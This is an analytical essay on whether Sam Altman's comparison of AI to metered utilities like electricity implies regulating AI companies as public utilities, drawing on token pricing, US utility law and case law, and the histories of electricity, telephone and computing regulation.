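# Does calling AI a utility imply regulating it as a public utility?

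## What did Altman say, and what does public-utility regulation involve?

A public utility is a business, such as an electricity or water company, that has special legal duties because many people depend on its service and competition does not protect them well. Public-utility regulation mainly governs what these businesses may charge, whom they must serve, how equally and reliably they must serve them, and who may enter the market. In the United States, a utility commission, usually a state body, approves the prices and enforces the duties.

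In March 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, compared the future of artificial intelligence to electricity and water. Commentators soon drew conclusions that Altman had not, including that a company selling something like electricity would end up regulated like an electricity company. Whether that follows depends on what Altman meant by "utility" and what the word means in law.

### The remark and its setting

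Altman spoke in Washington on 11 March 2026, at an event that the asset manager BlackRock and its subsidiary Global Infrastructure Partners held for policymakers, executives and labour leaders (BlackRock, *2026 Infrastructure Summit*). The interviewer, Adebayo Ogunlesi, heads Global Infrastructure Partners and also sits on OpenAI's board (Gizmodo, *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*). Much of the conversation was about why OpenAI spends so much on data centres.

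In Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, Altman's utility remark comes a few minutes after Ogunlesi asked what OpenAI was spending its newly raised $110 billion on. Altman replied that infrastructure was among the hardest parts of the business, because OpenAI needs so much of it and has to commit so far in advance. He said the company did this because it wanted to make intelligence "too cheap to meter", an old phrase from the energy industry that, he conceded, "didn't quite work". About a minute and a half later, he said he expected OpenAI and every other model provider to make money by selling tokens, the small units of text or other data in which providers measure AI use. In the sentence that was widely repeated, he then said OpenAI expected intelligence to become a utility like electricity and water, where "people buy it from us on a meter" for any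 purpose they choose.

Altman then discussed what would happen if there were too little computing power, which AI models get from specialised chips in large data centres. In that case, he said, OpenAI cannot sell the service, or the price climbs and the service "kind of goes to rich people", or society decides centrally which uses deserve the limited supply. He thought central decisions of that kind "almost always go badly". He proposed building so much capacity that nobody has to choose. He thus used the comparison with electricity to argue for investment, treating price and access as consequences of scarcity that more construction would fix.

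Regulation came up later, when Ogunlesi asked about an earlier remark on autocratic and democratic AI. Altman said he strongly believed in capitalism and in governments that do not "interfere too much", but he made an exception for a technology that could reshape the economy and the balance of power between states. He said companies like OpenAI were moving into a "critical infrastructure role" and society had to agree on the rules and limits through the democratic process. The examples he gave were uses for which the technology is not ready and uses that could do great harm. He did not propose price controls or an obligation to serve anyone, though a reader could stretch his remark about rules and limits to cover prices.

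News sites reported the talk within a day. The clip circulated again in late May, and some of the new coverage presented the talk as recent. Tom's Guide, in *People will buy intelligence from us on a meter*, embedded a post on X from 25 May and called the appearance recent. Noqta, in *Altman Pitches AI as a Metered Utility Like Electricity at BlackRock Summit* (2026), said on 28 May that Altman had spoken "this week", though the talk was eleven weeks old. IBTimes UK's *BlackRock Summit Bombshell*, from June, gives the correct month. The later coverage also raised sharper worries than the first reports. Tom's Guide asked what happens if a handful of companies control advanced reasoning, if only some people can afford the better version, and if schools and governments come to depend on private systems. Utility law developed around similar worries about dependence and control.

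### Tokens and the meter

AI providers meter usage in tokens, much as electric utilities meter it in kilowatt-hours. In English a token is roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The provider charges one rate for the tokens a customer sends (input) and another for the tokens the model generates (output). Output includes reasoning tokens, which the model generates while working out its answer but which do not appear in it. Input that the system has kept from an earlier request costs less.

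OpenAI calculates a charge by dividing each token count by a million, multiplying by the rate, and adding up the results, according to its rate card for large business customers. Suppose a customer sends a 3,000-word document (about 4,000 tokens) and asks for a 300-word summary (about 400 tokens). If the model also uses 1,600 reasoning tokens, the output comes to 2,000 tokens. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, gives the November prices of OpenAI's two newest models per million tokens. Sol, the model for everyday work, costs $2 for input and $10 for output, and Astra, the model for the hardest projects, costs $8 and $40. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the small model GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50.

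| Model | 4,000 input tokens | 2,000 output tokens | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.0004 | $0.0010 | $0.0014 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.008 | $0.020 | $0.028 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.032 | $0.080 | $0.112 |

The summary costs just under three cents with Sol, and more than half of that is for the hidden reasoning. If all three models used the same number of tokens, the most expensive would cost eighty times as much as the cheapest.

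The comparison with electricity weakens in practice because a token is not a fixed amount of anything the customer wants, whereas a kilowatt-hour is the same amount of energy whoever supplies it. Models divide the same text differently and need more or fewer tokens for the same job, so, as OpenAI warns, a lower price per million tokens need not mean a lower bill. With the November release, Astra's price per token fell by 20%, yet on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, the new version scored 5.2 points higher than the old one at less than a third of the cost, as Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. In September, six months after Altman talked of a meter, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "pricing tokens doesn't make any sense" and that buyers should look at the price of a completed task, according to the blog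 of CloudZero, a vendor.

OpenAI nonetheless already charges by usage. Its newer agreements with large businesses charge by the token instead of by the message, while individual subscribers still buy plans with usage limits. Some services are priced in other units, such as five cents a minute for live voice and $10 per thousand web searches. Batch processing of GPT-6 Astra costs half the standard rate, a fast mode costs double, and the fastest costs six times as much. These prices are already a small example of Altman's point about scarcity, since the customers who pay most get their answers soonest.

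The hope that AI will be too cheap to meter is compatible with the plan to sell it by the meter if the hope concerns small uses and the plan concerns large ones. Prices have fallen. In March Altman said the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had dropped about a thousandfold in sixteen months, and OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced an 80% price cut for the company's cheapest model. At such rates, metering ordinary questions may stop being worth the trouble. But Altman also expected some customers to spend tens of millions of dollars, and one day billions, on a single valuable problem, and no company will leave that use unmetered.

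### Four meanings of "utility"

An electricity company is a utility in at least four ways, and because they coincide there, people seldom tell them apart. It sells a metered service, which customers pay for according to the amount they use. Its product is a general input, something that goes into almost every other kind of work. Its product is also a necessity, which people cannot reasonably do without. And the company is a public utility in the legal sense, with special duties that other businesses do not have. (Economists use the word for plain usefulness as well. When Altman told the same audience that AI had crossed into "major economic utility", as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, he meant only that it had become useful enough to matter to the economy.)

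Altman said that AI will be a metered service. He also treated AI as a general input, saying he wanted people to "just use it for everything". He came close to calling it a necessity when he looked forward to a time when the head of a large company, the president of a major country or a Nobel Prize-winning scientist could not do the job without heavy use of AI. But that is a forecast about a few unusual jobs, which is weaker than saying that a household without AI would be like one without water. The Blaze, in *Sam Altman tells BlackRock he wants AI on a meter* (2026), reported that he had likened AI to "lifesaving utilities" that people typically regard as human rights. The transcript contains nothing that strong, although OpenAI's phrase "Right to AI" comes closer to that claim. Altman did not mention legal duties.

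Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, used a similar expression in May 2026. In the interview published as Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI*, Lehane called AI an "infrastructure technology" and "a utility for intelligence". Lehane's explanation again used electricity, but as a general input that people had learned they could plug into and build on, with no mention of a meter. Lehane added that OpenAI wanted to build an intelligence that is accessible, cheap and abundant, for the many as well as the few. Utility commissions also deal with access and price, but Lehane was describing a company's aim, which OpenAI may pursue or give up as it sees fit, whereas a utility must fulfil its duty even when that costs money. On the law, Axios summarised Lehane's position as a need for "light regs" and contracts, alongside the idea of a new public-private hybrid.

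Neither Altman nor Lehane asked for regulation of prices or service. Both were describing a product and a market they hoped for.

### What the law requires of an electricity company

A company that owns the electric wires in an Illinois town has far less freedom than a shop. The state's utility commission, the Illinois Commerce Commission, regulates it under the Public Utilities Act.

A shop sets its own prices, but an electricity company may by law collect only charges that are "just and reasonable", according to *Just and reasonable rates and charges* on FindLaw. The Illinois General Assembly's *220 ILCS 5/9-102* requires the company to file its complete schedule of charges with the commission and keep it open to the public. To charge more, the company files a new schedule. If the commission opens a hearing, the company must prove that the new charges are reasonable, and the commission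 may accept all of them, accept some or substitute different ones, under the General Assembly's *220 ILCS 5/9-201*. The Village of Homer Glen, an Illinois municipality, explains in an account of the state's water companies that rates must be fair both to customers and to investors, who have a right to a reasonable return. The commission can therefore also correct a charge that is too low.

Utilities also have a duty to serve. The Illinois General Assembly's *Duties of public utilities; nondiscrimination* requires a utility to supply everyone who applies and is reasonably entitled to the service, on reasonable notice and without delay. An electricity company therefore has to connect such a household even if it would rather not, whereas a shop can decline an order or close an unprofitable branch.

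The company must also treat its customers equally, though a factory and a flat may belong to different classes with different rates. Under the provision in Counsel Stack's *220 Ill. Comp. Stat. 9-250*, the commission can replace any charge that it finds discriminatory or preferential, so the company needs a reason for the difference that it can defend at a hearing.

The section of the Act that imposes the duty to serve also requires reliability. The company's equipment and service must be adequate and efficient, and must promote the safety, health, comfort and convenience of customers, employees and the public. A company would therefore break the law if it met its price limit by letting the wires decay.

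Finally, the state controls entry into the market. A new utility may not do business in Illinois until the commission certifies that "public convenience and necessity" require it, according to the text of the Act in a bill before the Illinois General Assembly. An existing utility needs a certificate before it builds new plant, according to OpenEI's *Certificate of Public Convenience and Necessity Process*. Similarly, a gas or electric company in New York needs its commission's approval before it starts building a plant, under a statute that FindLaw reproduces.

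These rules depend on one another. If the company could set any price, it could evade its duty to serve by quoting unwanted customers more than they could pay. If it had to serve costly customers at a regulated price while a newcomer could serve only the profitable ones, it would lose the income that pays for the rest, which is one reason to control entry. And because customers pay for new facilities through their rates, someone has to check that those facilities are needed. A person who calls for AI to be "regulated like a utility" may want only one of these rules, such as equal treatment, but each rule tends to require others.

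OpenAI currently publishes a list of rates, as a utility does under this system, but it writes the list itself and changes it when it likes. The 80% price cut took effect on the day the company announced it. OpenAI's rate card for large businesses refers them to their own agreements for discounts, whereas an Illinois utility must file the contracts that affect its rates, and the commission can undo a preferential one.

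Even ordinary utilities sometimes fit only some of the four meanings. The Illinois commission regulates privately owned water companies but not municipal ones, as Village of Homer Glen officials point out. A town that runs its own waterworks can therefore sell a necessity by the meter without asking the commission to approve its prices.

### From the comparison to the regulation

Some of Altman's critics went straight from one meaning of "utility" to another. Roborhythms, a small blog, quoted with approval the argument that if intelligence becomes like electricity, OpenAI must eventually become a regulated utility with thin margins and government oversight. Gizmodo inferred from the same word that AI "will need to be subsidized by the government", a suspicion fed by OpenAI executives' earlier talk of a federal backstop. The word does not imply subsidy either, since in the Illinois system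 the investors' return comes out of customers' rates.

The argument for regulation needs more steps than that. Written out in full, it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI is, or soon will be, a metered service and a general input to most kinds of work.
2. People and businesses depend on it so heavily that losing access, or paying an excessive price, would do them serious harm.
3. Competition among AI companies does not protect them from that harm.
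4. There is an identifiable business to which utility rules could apply, whether it makes the chips, rents out the computing power, trains the models or sells the applications.
5. Utility rules would protect customers better than lighter measures, such as competition law or a subsidy for those who cannot pay, and the benefit would outweigh the costs, including any slowing of improvement.
6. The law should therefore regulate that business as a public utility.

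Altman's remark states the first premise as a prediction, and his forecasts about presidents and chief executives give some support to the second. On competition, he told Ogunlesi that the scientific principles behind AI will become so widely known that they will "fit on a T-shirt", which ought to help new rivals. But he also expected companies to differ, perhaps most of all, in how much infrastructure they have, which favours those that have already built it. The fourth and fifth premises concern the design of the rules, which he did not discuss.

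Comparing AI to a utility can be apt even if the argument for regulating it as a public utility fails. If several companies sold interchangeable AI by the token and customers could switch suppliers quickly, people might well buy intelligence on a meter and use it for everything, as Altman predicted, with little need for a commission to approve the price.

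## Does selling a service by the meter make the seller a public utility in law?

Charging by the unit does not make a company a public utility in the United States. A petrol station sells fuel through a meter and is an ordinary business, while a telephone company may well be a utility even if it charges a flat monthly fee. A company usually becomes a utility because a legislature has put its kind of service under utility law and the company supplies that service "to the public", a phrase courts have interpreted in different ways.

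### How far a legislature may go

In 1871 Illinois set maximum charges for storing grain in Chicago's large warehouses and required the operators to get a licence. Munn and Scott, who ran one of the warehouses, refused to get one and kept charging their own rates, so the state fined them. They argued that the law deprived them of property without due process. A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877).

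The majority relied on a principle from the English judge Matthew Hale, who had written two centuries earlier that private property "affected with a public interest" is no longer purely private. For example, the owner of the only wharf in a port had to charge reasonable rates. In Chicago, grain from seven or eight western states passed through fourteen warehouses controlled by nine firms, and the operators agreed on their prices every year. The U.S. Supreme Court thought this might amount to a "virtual" monopoly. The business was new and no earlier statute had regulated it in this way, but the majority saw itself as applying an old principle to a new development in commerce.

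The Illinois constitution of 1870 declared all grain elevators to be public warehouses. Justice Field, in dissent, answered that there was "no magic in the language" that could turn a private business into a public one. A tailor's shop, he argued, would stay private even if the state called it a public workshop. The majority considered the warehouses public because of the facts of the grain trade, not the words of the constitution or the statute. If even a state constitution could not make a business public by calling it public, Sam Altman's comparison of AI with electricity cannot do so either.

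Field also complained that the principle had no limit, since the public has an interest in housing, cloth, books and nearly everything else people sell. The U.S. Supreme Court tried for a time to find a limit, and held in *Tyson v. Banton* (1927) that a legislature's declaration of a public interest did not bind judges reviewing a price law.

In *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), the U.S. Supreme Court stopped looking for a fixed class of businesses affected with a public interest. New York's Milk Control Board had set the shop price of a quart of milk at nine cents. A court convicted Nebbia, a Rochester grocer, of breaking the board's order by selling two quarts and a five-cent loaf of bread for eighteen cents, which in effect made the bread free. The Supreme Court accepted that the dairy industry was neither a public utility nor a monopoly, but upheld the fixed price anyway. It held that there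 was "no closed class or category" of businesses affected with a public interest, and that the phrase meant only that the state had an adequate reason to control an industry. A price law violates due process if it is arbitrary, discriminatory or plainly irrelevant to a policy the legislature is free to adopt.

A legislature could therefore regulate the price of AI without first proving that AI companies are utilities or monopolists, as long as it had a reasonable aim and respected the rest of the Constitution. But *Nebbia* only addresses what a legislature may do, and imposes no duty on anyone until a legislature acts.

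### The services on the list

State utility laws generally name the services they cover. The Supreme Court of Iowa's decision in *SZ Enterprises, LLC v. Iowa Utilities Board* (2014) depended on how the 2011 Iowa Code defined a public utility. The definition included anyone with facilities for furnishing "gas by piped distribution system or electricity to the public for compensation". In *PW Ventures, Inc. v. Nichols* (1988), the Supreme Court of Florida considered a statute that similarly covered those who supplied electricity or gas "to or for the public".

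Such a definition has two parts, the service and the public. Arizona's courts first ask whether a company fits the words of the definition in the state constitution. If it does, they then ask whether its business affects the public enough to need regulation.

An AI company would not meet the definition of a public utility under the provisions on gas and electricity. It uses a great deal of electricity, but its customers buy text, images and computer code. Even if a utility commission found AI very similar to electricity, it could not extend the definition to AI by analogy, because it has only the powers that the legislature or the state constitution gives it. The Supreme Court of Iowa refused to defer to the state's utilities board even on the meaning of "public utility", largely because the legislature had defined the term.

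The Supreme Court of Florida deferred more to its commission, giving the commission's reading great weight. But the dispute was over the words "to the public", and nobody doubted that the company would be supplying electricity. The court also reasoned that when a legislature expressly mentions one thing, it implies that others are excluded. The judges applied that rule to a list of exemptions, but it works equally well for a list of covered services.

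The law might still treat such a seller as a public utility in two other ways. First, some utility laws also cover communications, and whether a new digital service counts as communications depends on the exact wording, as the long dispute over broadband shows. Second, a court could apply the common law, the rules that judges developed without a statute. The common law required medieval millers to serve all comers, and Ohio relied on it when it sued Google.

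### Eight factors from an Arizona gas dispute

Once a service is on the list, a court may still have to decide whether a particular seller supplies it to the public. Many judges have used eight factors from the Supreme Court of Arizona's *Natural Gas Service Co. v. Serv-Yu Cooperative* (1950). In that case, some large customers of a regulated gas company had formed a cooperative to buy gas directly from the pipeline company. Because the cooperative would sell only to its members, it argued that it was not serving the public.

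The court had at first ruled against the cooperative because of what its founding documents allowed it to do. On rehearing, the judges admitted that this reasoning was too broad. They kept the result but gave a longer list of considerations:

1. what the company actually does;
2. whether it has dedicated its property to public use;
3. what its articles of incorporation authorise, and for what purposes;
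4. whether it deals in a commodity in which the public is generally held to have an interest;
5. whether it monopolises its territory or intends to;
6. whether it accepts substantially all requests for service;
7. whether it serves customers under contracts and reserves the right to discriminate, which "is not always controlling";
8. whether it competes, or might compete, with companies whose business already has a public character.

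The cooperative was open to anyone who applied and paid the fee, and its secretary testified that its only purpose was to eliminate the existing gas company. The Supreme Court of Arizona concluded, before the cooperative had sold any gas, that it could not escape regulation by calling its customers members.

The seventh factor matters for any company whose terms of service let it turn people away. The cooperative had proposed that a business is a utility only if the public has a right to demand its service. The judges found this circular, since that right normally follows from being a utility. They also relied on an Ohio case about a gas company with nineteen industrial customers and twelve private ones, all under written contracts. The Ohio court held that the company was a utility even though it had refused some applicants and never offered to serve everyone. The Ohio judges feared that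 otherwise any company could pick the best customers by private contract and leave the rest to the regulated utilities.

Being a utility did not automatically bring every duty either. The Arizona judges expressly left open whether anyone could order the cooperative to serve non-members.

### Two companies that sold electricity to one customer

In both the Florida and Iowa cases, a company planned to put generating equipment on a customer's site, keep ownership of it and sell the customer the power. Each company asked the regulator in advance whether this would make it a public utility. Both regulators said yes, but the courts upheld only the Florida regulator's decision.

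In Florida, PW Ventures wanted to build a plant at an industrial complex owned by the manufacturer Pratt and Whitney. Under the proposed "take or pay" contract, the buyer would have to pay for an agreed quantity even if it did not use it all. PW Ventures argued that a bargain between two businesses was not a sale to the public. The Supreme Court of Florida disagreed, reading "the public" as any member of the public, though it admitted that the issue was "not without doubt".

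The judges deferred to the commission, but also gave two reasons of their own. First, the legislature had exempted certain sales of gas to industrial customers, and water systems serving a hundred people or fewer, but had made no similar exception for electricity. Second, if unregulated companies could take a utility's largest customers one at a time, the remaining households and small businesses would have to cover its fixed costs. If Pratt and Whitney had owned the plant and used the power itself, the commission would have had no authority over it.

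In Iowa, Eagle Point Solar planned to put solar panels on a building owned by the city of Dubuque. The city would pay for each kilowatt-hour the panels produced and keep buying the rest of its electricity from the local utility. The Iowa Utilities Board strongly emphasized the unit price and argued in court that selling by the kilowatt-hour was a clearer test than the eight factors.

The Supreme Court of Iowa rejected that test. The judges pointed out that under the board's rule, a university engineering class that built a solar project and sold its output to a nearby farm by the kilowatt-hour would be a public utility and have to file its prices with the board. They also noted that the board would not have regulated the same panels if the city had owned them or rented them under an ordinary lease. The city and Eagle Point had already switched to a lease to avoid the legal trouble, changing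 only the method of payment.

So the court weighed the factors and found that, on balance, they went against regulation. The city had bargained freely and could have chosen another supplier. If the panels failed, the building would still have power from the grid. The board's best argument, which had succeeded in Florida, was that Eagle Point would skim off profitable customers. The judges said this had "considerable appeal" but found no evidence in the record of how much harm it would do. Two justices dissented, mainly because they thought the board was better placed to make such a judgment.

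The rulings differ on how far judges should defer to a regulator and on whether selling to one customer is enough to make the seller a utility. Neither court treated metered billing as decisive. The company ruled a utility in Florida had the less strictly metered contract, since its customer might have had to pay for power it did not take. The Iowa company charged strictly by the kilowatt-hour and was ruled not to be a utility.

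The Florida judges' main reason also applies poorly to AI. They were protecting an existing system in which regulated companies had monopolies and had built plants to serve everyone in their areas, and AI has no such system for a newcomer to undermine.

### The factors applied to AI sold by the token

This example is an illustration, not a prediction of any ruling. Suppose a state added AI services to its statutory list and its courts used the eight factors to decide which sellers served the public. Suppose also that a company sells access to a general AI model by the token. Anyone with a payment card can open an account on standard terms, but the company bars some users and uses and negotiates separate contracts with large businesses. It has several rivals.

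| Factor | The imaginary company | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Actual business | Sells a general service to a large and varied group | Towards utility status |
| 2. Dedication to public use | Advertises widely and lets almost anyone sign up | Towards |
| 3. Articles and purposes | Depends on its founding documents | Unclear |
| 4. Commodity of public interest | Widely useful, but new to utility law | Unclear |
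| 5. Monopoly | Several rivals, though they may not be close substitutes | Against, on these facts |
| 6. Accepts most requests | Accepts most customers, with exceptions | Towards |
| 7. Contracts and discrimination | Standard terms for most, negotiated terms for some | Unclear |
| 8. Competition with regulated companies | No regulated AI company exists to compete with | Against |

A lawyer could offer Altman's remark about selling intelligence like water as evidence under the second and third factors. The trial court in the Iowa case looked at Eagle Point's sales brochures, as well as its founding documents, for signs that the company meant to act as a utility. But the remark would be weak evidence, because the Supreme Court of Arizona held that the circumstances show whether an owner has dedicated property to public use, whatever the owner says about it.

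The fourth factor is harder to apply. If it depends on what courts have recognised in the past, AI has a weak case because it is new. The Iowa judges, however, asked how much the customer needed the service and what would happen if it failed. A business that can send its work to a second AI provider within minutes is in much the same position as Dubuque with its connection to the grid. A business that has built its operations around a single model, and would need months to move, is more like a house with no other source of power.

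The seventh factor could go either way. The Iowa judges contrasted Eagle Point's customised rooftop systems with interchangeable commodities that everyone needs, such as water. AI providers bill in standard units, tokens, but what customers get for them varies. The eighth factor could reverse over time. If a state regulated one AI provider as a utility, with costly duties to the public, unregulated rivals could take its best customers, and the Florida argument would start to apply to AI.

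The Supreme Court of Iowa treats weighing the factors as a practical judgment, so counting how many fall on each side would not decide the case. Before going through the factors, the court named two reasons why the public might have an interest in a sale. The seller may have far more bargaining power than the buyer, or people may need the supply to continue without interruption. For AI, these reasons depend on whether customers have real alternatives and how badly they would suffer without the service, neither of which can be determined from the price per token.

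### Sitaraman's family resemblance

A legislature deciding whether to add a service to the list needs a broader test than a court reading a statute. Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, offers one. Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, begins the October essay with Altman's remark and then asks what the businesses that American law has treated as utilities had in common. They include railways, telephone companies and banks, and also wharves, slaughterhouses and blacksmiths who shod horses. (Field, in the *Munn* dissent, had used the blacksmith as an example of a business that nobody would think public.)

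Sitaraman concludes that lawmakers decided which businesses were public utilities by analogy, never by a mechanical test. These businesses resemble one another but don't all share the same features, though three are common.

Utilities tend to be inputs to many other activities, as a railway is to farming and manufacturing. AI clearly fits this description if people use it as widely as Altman hopes.

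They also tend to provide services rather than goods. A customer cannot trade a service as easily as a sack of flour, which gives the provider some power. AI sold by the token is fairly close to a service, since a buyer can pass on an answer but not the ability to ask another question. An open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it, is closer to a good.

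Finally, public utilities usually face limited competition. One firm or a few may supply the whole market most efficiently. The service may become more valuable as more people use it, as a telephone network does. Customers may be stuck with one supplier because switching is expensive. Companies may have to connect their systems to one another, as postal services do across borders. Sitaraman requires only one of these conditions, so an industry with several large firms could qualify. Judging whether AI meets any of them requires evidence about costs and competition.

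Other scholars would set a stricter test. McNish, in *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem*, wants to reserve utility regulation for natural monopolies, services that a single enterprise ought to provide. Tyler McNish's test has five parts:

- economies of scale that never run out, or network effects;
- little difference between rival products;
- a monopoly part that can be separated from the rest of the business;
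- a monopoly that has lasted long enough to look natural;
- a social purpose.

McNish thinks most software fails the public utility test because products differ enough to allow workable competition. The test applies to a particular asset or service rather than a whole company, so finding that one part of an AI company is a utility would not make the rest of it one.

Some of this disagreement comes from the term "public utility." Cohen observes in *Public Utility for What?* that scholars use it for a type of resource, a type of regulation, or both. Sitaraman's list describes a type of resource. If AI has the features on that list, a legislature has a reason to consider utility rules, but an AI company has no new duties until the legislature enacts them.

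### What the meter adds, and what a law would need

Metering has some legal use. It helps to show that a company supplies its service "for compensation", although a flat fee would show that too. It can also help to show that a transaction is a sale rather than a lease, a difference that mattered greatly to the Iowa board. If a state did regulate AI prices, the company could publish its rates per billing unit, and the commission could compare what different customers are charged per unit.

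To make AI companies public utilities, a legislature would first have to define the service. "Artificial intelligence" alone could cover a spam filter or the software in a camera, so the legislature would need to specify whether it meant general models, the computing power behind them or the applications built on them. It would also need to set a threshold below which suppliers were exempt. Florida exempted water systems serving a hundred people or fewer, and Colorado exempts the outside owner of solar equipment on a customer's property if the equipment supplies no more than 120% of what the site consumes in an average year. Without a threshold, a student who charged friends to use a model on a home computer might face the same question as the engineering class in Iowa.

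The law would then have to give an agency authority over these companies and state their duties. If a state passed the law instead of Congress, the companies could object that they serve customers across the country from data centres in a few places. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar objection in *Munn* because the grain warehouses did their business entirely within Illinois. That reasoning would be harder to apply to AI.

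After *Nebbia*, a legislature can also require equal treatment or limit a price without declaring the industry a public utility, as New York did when it regulated milk prices.

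## What happened when earlier services were called utilities?

For more than a century before Sam Altman compared AI to a public utility, people had compared electricity, the telephone, computing, broadband and web search to utilities, or asked for them to be treated as utilities by law. Electricity and telephone companies became regulated monopolies, while computing and web search companies did not. Broadband moved in and out of regulation several times.

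### Electricity: Insull's exchange

On 7 June 1898, Samuel Insull gave a speech called "Public Control and Private Operation" to the annual convention of the National Electric Light Association, the trade body of the American electricity industry. He was the association's president and also ran the Chicago Edison Company.

At the time, city governments gave electric companies permission to string their wires, and could license several companies for the same streets. According to the extracts in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *1898's Historic Speech*, Insull said that acute competition "necessarily frightens the investor" and forces companies to pay a very high price for capital. He concluded that customers would get the best service at the lowest price only if one company had exclusive control of a territory.

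Samuel Insull asked for a legal monopoly and offered public control of prices in return. McDonald writes in *Samuel Insull and the Movement for State Utility Regulatory Commissions* (online 2012) that the offer shocked Insull's contemporaries. According to MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, Insull made it because he expected protection from rivals to lower the interest his company paid, and because he preferred a state regulator to city politics or a takeover by the city.

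People later called this exchange the regulatory compact. The company agrees to serve everyone in its territory at prices that a commission approves. The state keeps rivals out and allows prices high enough to cover reasonable costs, including a fair return to investors. The term describes the system rather than a signed contract, and the company has a chance to earn the return but no guarantee of it.

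A hypothetical $100 million power station shows why capital mattered so much. Investors who fear that a rival will take half the customers may demand a return of 10%, or $10 million a year. If no rival can enter, they may accept 6%, or $6 million. Customers could in principle save the $4 million difference, but they can no longer leave if the company becomes wasteful, so someone has to check its costs.

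Wisconsin and New York gave state commissions power over electric companies in 1907, and most other states followed within about a decade. Insull's state, Illinois, passed its law in 1913, fifteen years after the speech. Many reformers also supported state regulation because they distrusted city councils and disliked seeing several sets of wires in one street. *Regulation Public Policy Industry Lock in*, a study of how the state systems arose, puts more weight on industry groups that used policy-making to build the market structure they preferred. Both accounts can be true. Economists still dispute whether the commissions lowered prices.

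Insull based his case on the cost of capital and the waste of duplicate equipment, so he did not need to persuade anyone that electricity resembled some older utility.

### The telephone: what Vail meant by "universal service"

After Bell's telephone patents expired in 1894, almost anyone in the United States could start a telephone company. In thousands of cities, independent companies competed with the Bell system, which AT&T headed. The rival networks did not connect, so a shopkeeper who wanted to reach everyone in town had to pay for a telephone on each one.

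This arrangement had advantages, though critics called it a nuisance. Mueller's history of the period, *Universal Service* (1997), gives figures for Indianapolis. In 1898 a business there paid $72 a year for a telephone that reached 2,286 other subscribers. After a competitor arrived, a business that subscribed to both systems paid $94 a year and could reach 21,000. The yearly cost per reachable subscriber fell from about three cents to less than half a cent.

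Theodore Vail returned to AT&T as president in 1907 and gave the company the slogan "One System, One Policy, Universal Service". Most people now understand universal service as a policy of making a service affordable to everyone, usually with subsidies. Mueller argues that Vail instead meant a single network on which every subscriber could call every other. Vail made no firm commitment to put a telephone in every home.

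Vail reasoned that a telephone becomes more valuable as it reaches more people, and that nobody can predict whom they will need to call. He concluded that separate networks were not true substitutes, because each reached different people. Regulators could have ordered the rivals to connect, and a growing number wanted to. Vail objected that this would let small companies exploit the network Bell had built, and that a patchwork of systems would work badly. He favored a monopoly instead, and accepted government regulation of rates and service in return. He wrote in AT&T's 1910 annual report, as quoted by the libertarian site Mises Wire, that effective competition and regulation "cannot be had at the same time".

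Public opinion was almost evenly divided in 1907, according to Mueller, and many users feared a monopoly's prices more than the trouble of a second telephone. Without waiting for the public to decide, Vail had Bell offer easier terms to independent companies in places it did not serve, which added their subscribers to Bell's network and kept those subscribers out of rival networks. In Richmond, Indiana, where the independent exchange had 2,400 subscribers and Bell's had 100, a Bell manager connected Bell's long-distance lines to the independent exchange even though Vail disapproved.

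Government regulation followed in stages. The Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 gave the federal Interstate Commerce Commission authority over interstate telephone service and left the states' authority in place, as Gabel notes in an account of early telephone regulation. In 1913, under threat of an antitrust case, AT&T promised in the Kingsbury Commitment to stop buying competing independents. But the Attorney General decided in 1914 that the promise still allowed competing local exchanges to merge, according to History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted*. From 1917 AT&T could buy competitors if it sold as many telephone stations to other independents as it acquired. In 1921 Congress passed the Willis-Graham Act, which let regulators approve telephone mergers despite antitrust law.

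AT&T remained profitable under regulation. Gabel reports that from 1913 to 1935 its long-distance division earned an average of 10.9% a year on its net investment, and its local companies earned 6.72%. The free-market Mackinac Center points out in *When did telecommunications regulation take root?* that AT&T, as the dominant company, had the most to gain from barriers to new competitors.

Mueller's evidence also weakens the common defence that only a protected monopoly could have brought the telephone to nearly everyone. Much of the telephone's rapid spread to small towns and farms happened while Bell and the independents were competing. Vail's point about a divided network was stronger, but requiring the companies to connect their networks might have solved that problem without a monopoly.

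### Computing: the utility that never came

In 1961, the computer scientist John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" a few years earlier, predicted that computing might someday be organised as a public utility, as the telephone system was. He was speaking at the centennial of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Alan O. Mann had already raised the idea in "Computer Power: A Public Utility?", an article in the April 1959 issue of the magazine Computers and Automation.

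Few businesses could afford a large computer. McCarthy was promoting time-sharing, in which many people use one machine at once from terminals connected by telephone lines. Each customer would pay only for the computing they used. Apart from the hardware, this arrangement is close to what Altman described 65 years later.

In *The Computers of Tomorrow* (1964), Martin Greenberger, who taught at MIT's management school, compared computing with electricity. He saw that both could do almost any kind of job. But electricity is much the same wherever it comes from, while the course of a computation depends on what the user does. Greenberger also gave arguments for and against making this "information utility" a regulated monopoly.

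Nobody could store computation, so a company would need enough expensive machines to meet demand in its busiest hour. It would also have to write an enormous operating program, and society might waste a great deal if several companies each wrote their own. These points favoured a regulated monopoly. But the telephone lines already existed, so rival companies would not need to lay their own, and competition would encourage imagination and hard work. Greenberger thought a regulated monopoly might prove the better choice. If the industry stayed private, he expected one or two giant firms to dominate it.

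The management writer Peter Drucker was more confident. In a 1967 passage reprinted in Infostory's *Peter Drucker on Managing Moron Computers and the Information Utility (1967)* (2016), he predicted that in twenty years a typical large company would be about as likely to own a computer as a steam-generating plant. Computers would become "a common carrier, a public utility". A common carrier is a business, such as a railway, that must serve everyone on equal terms.

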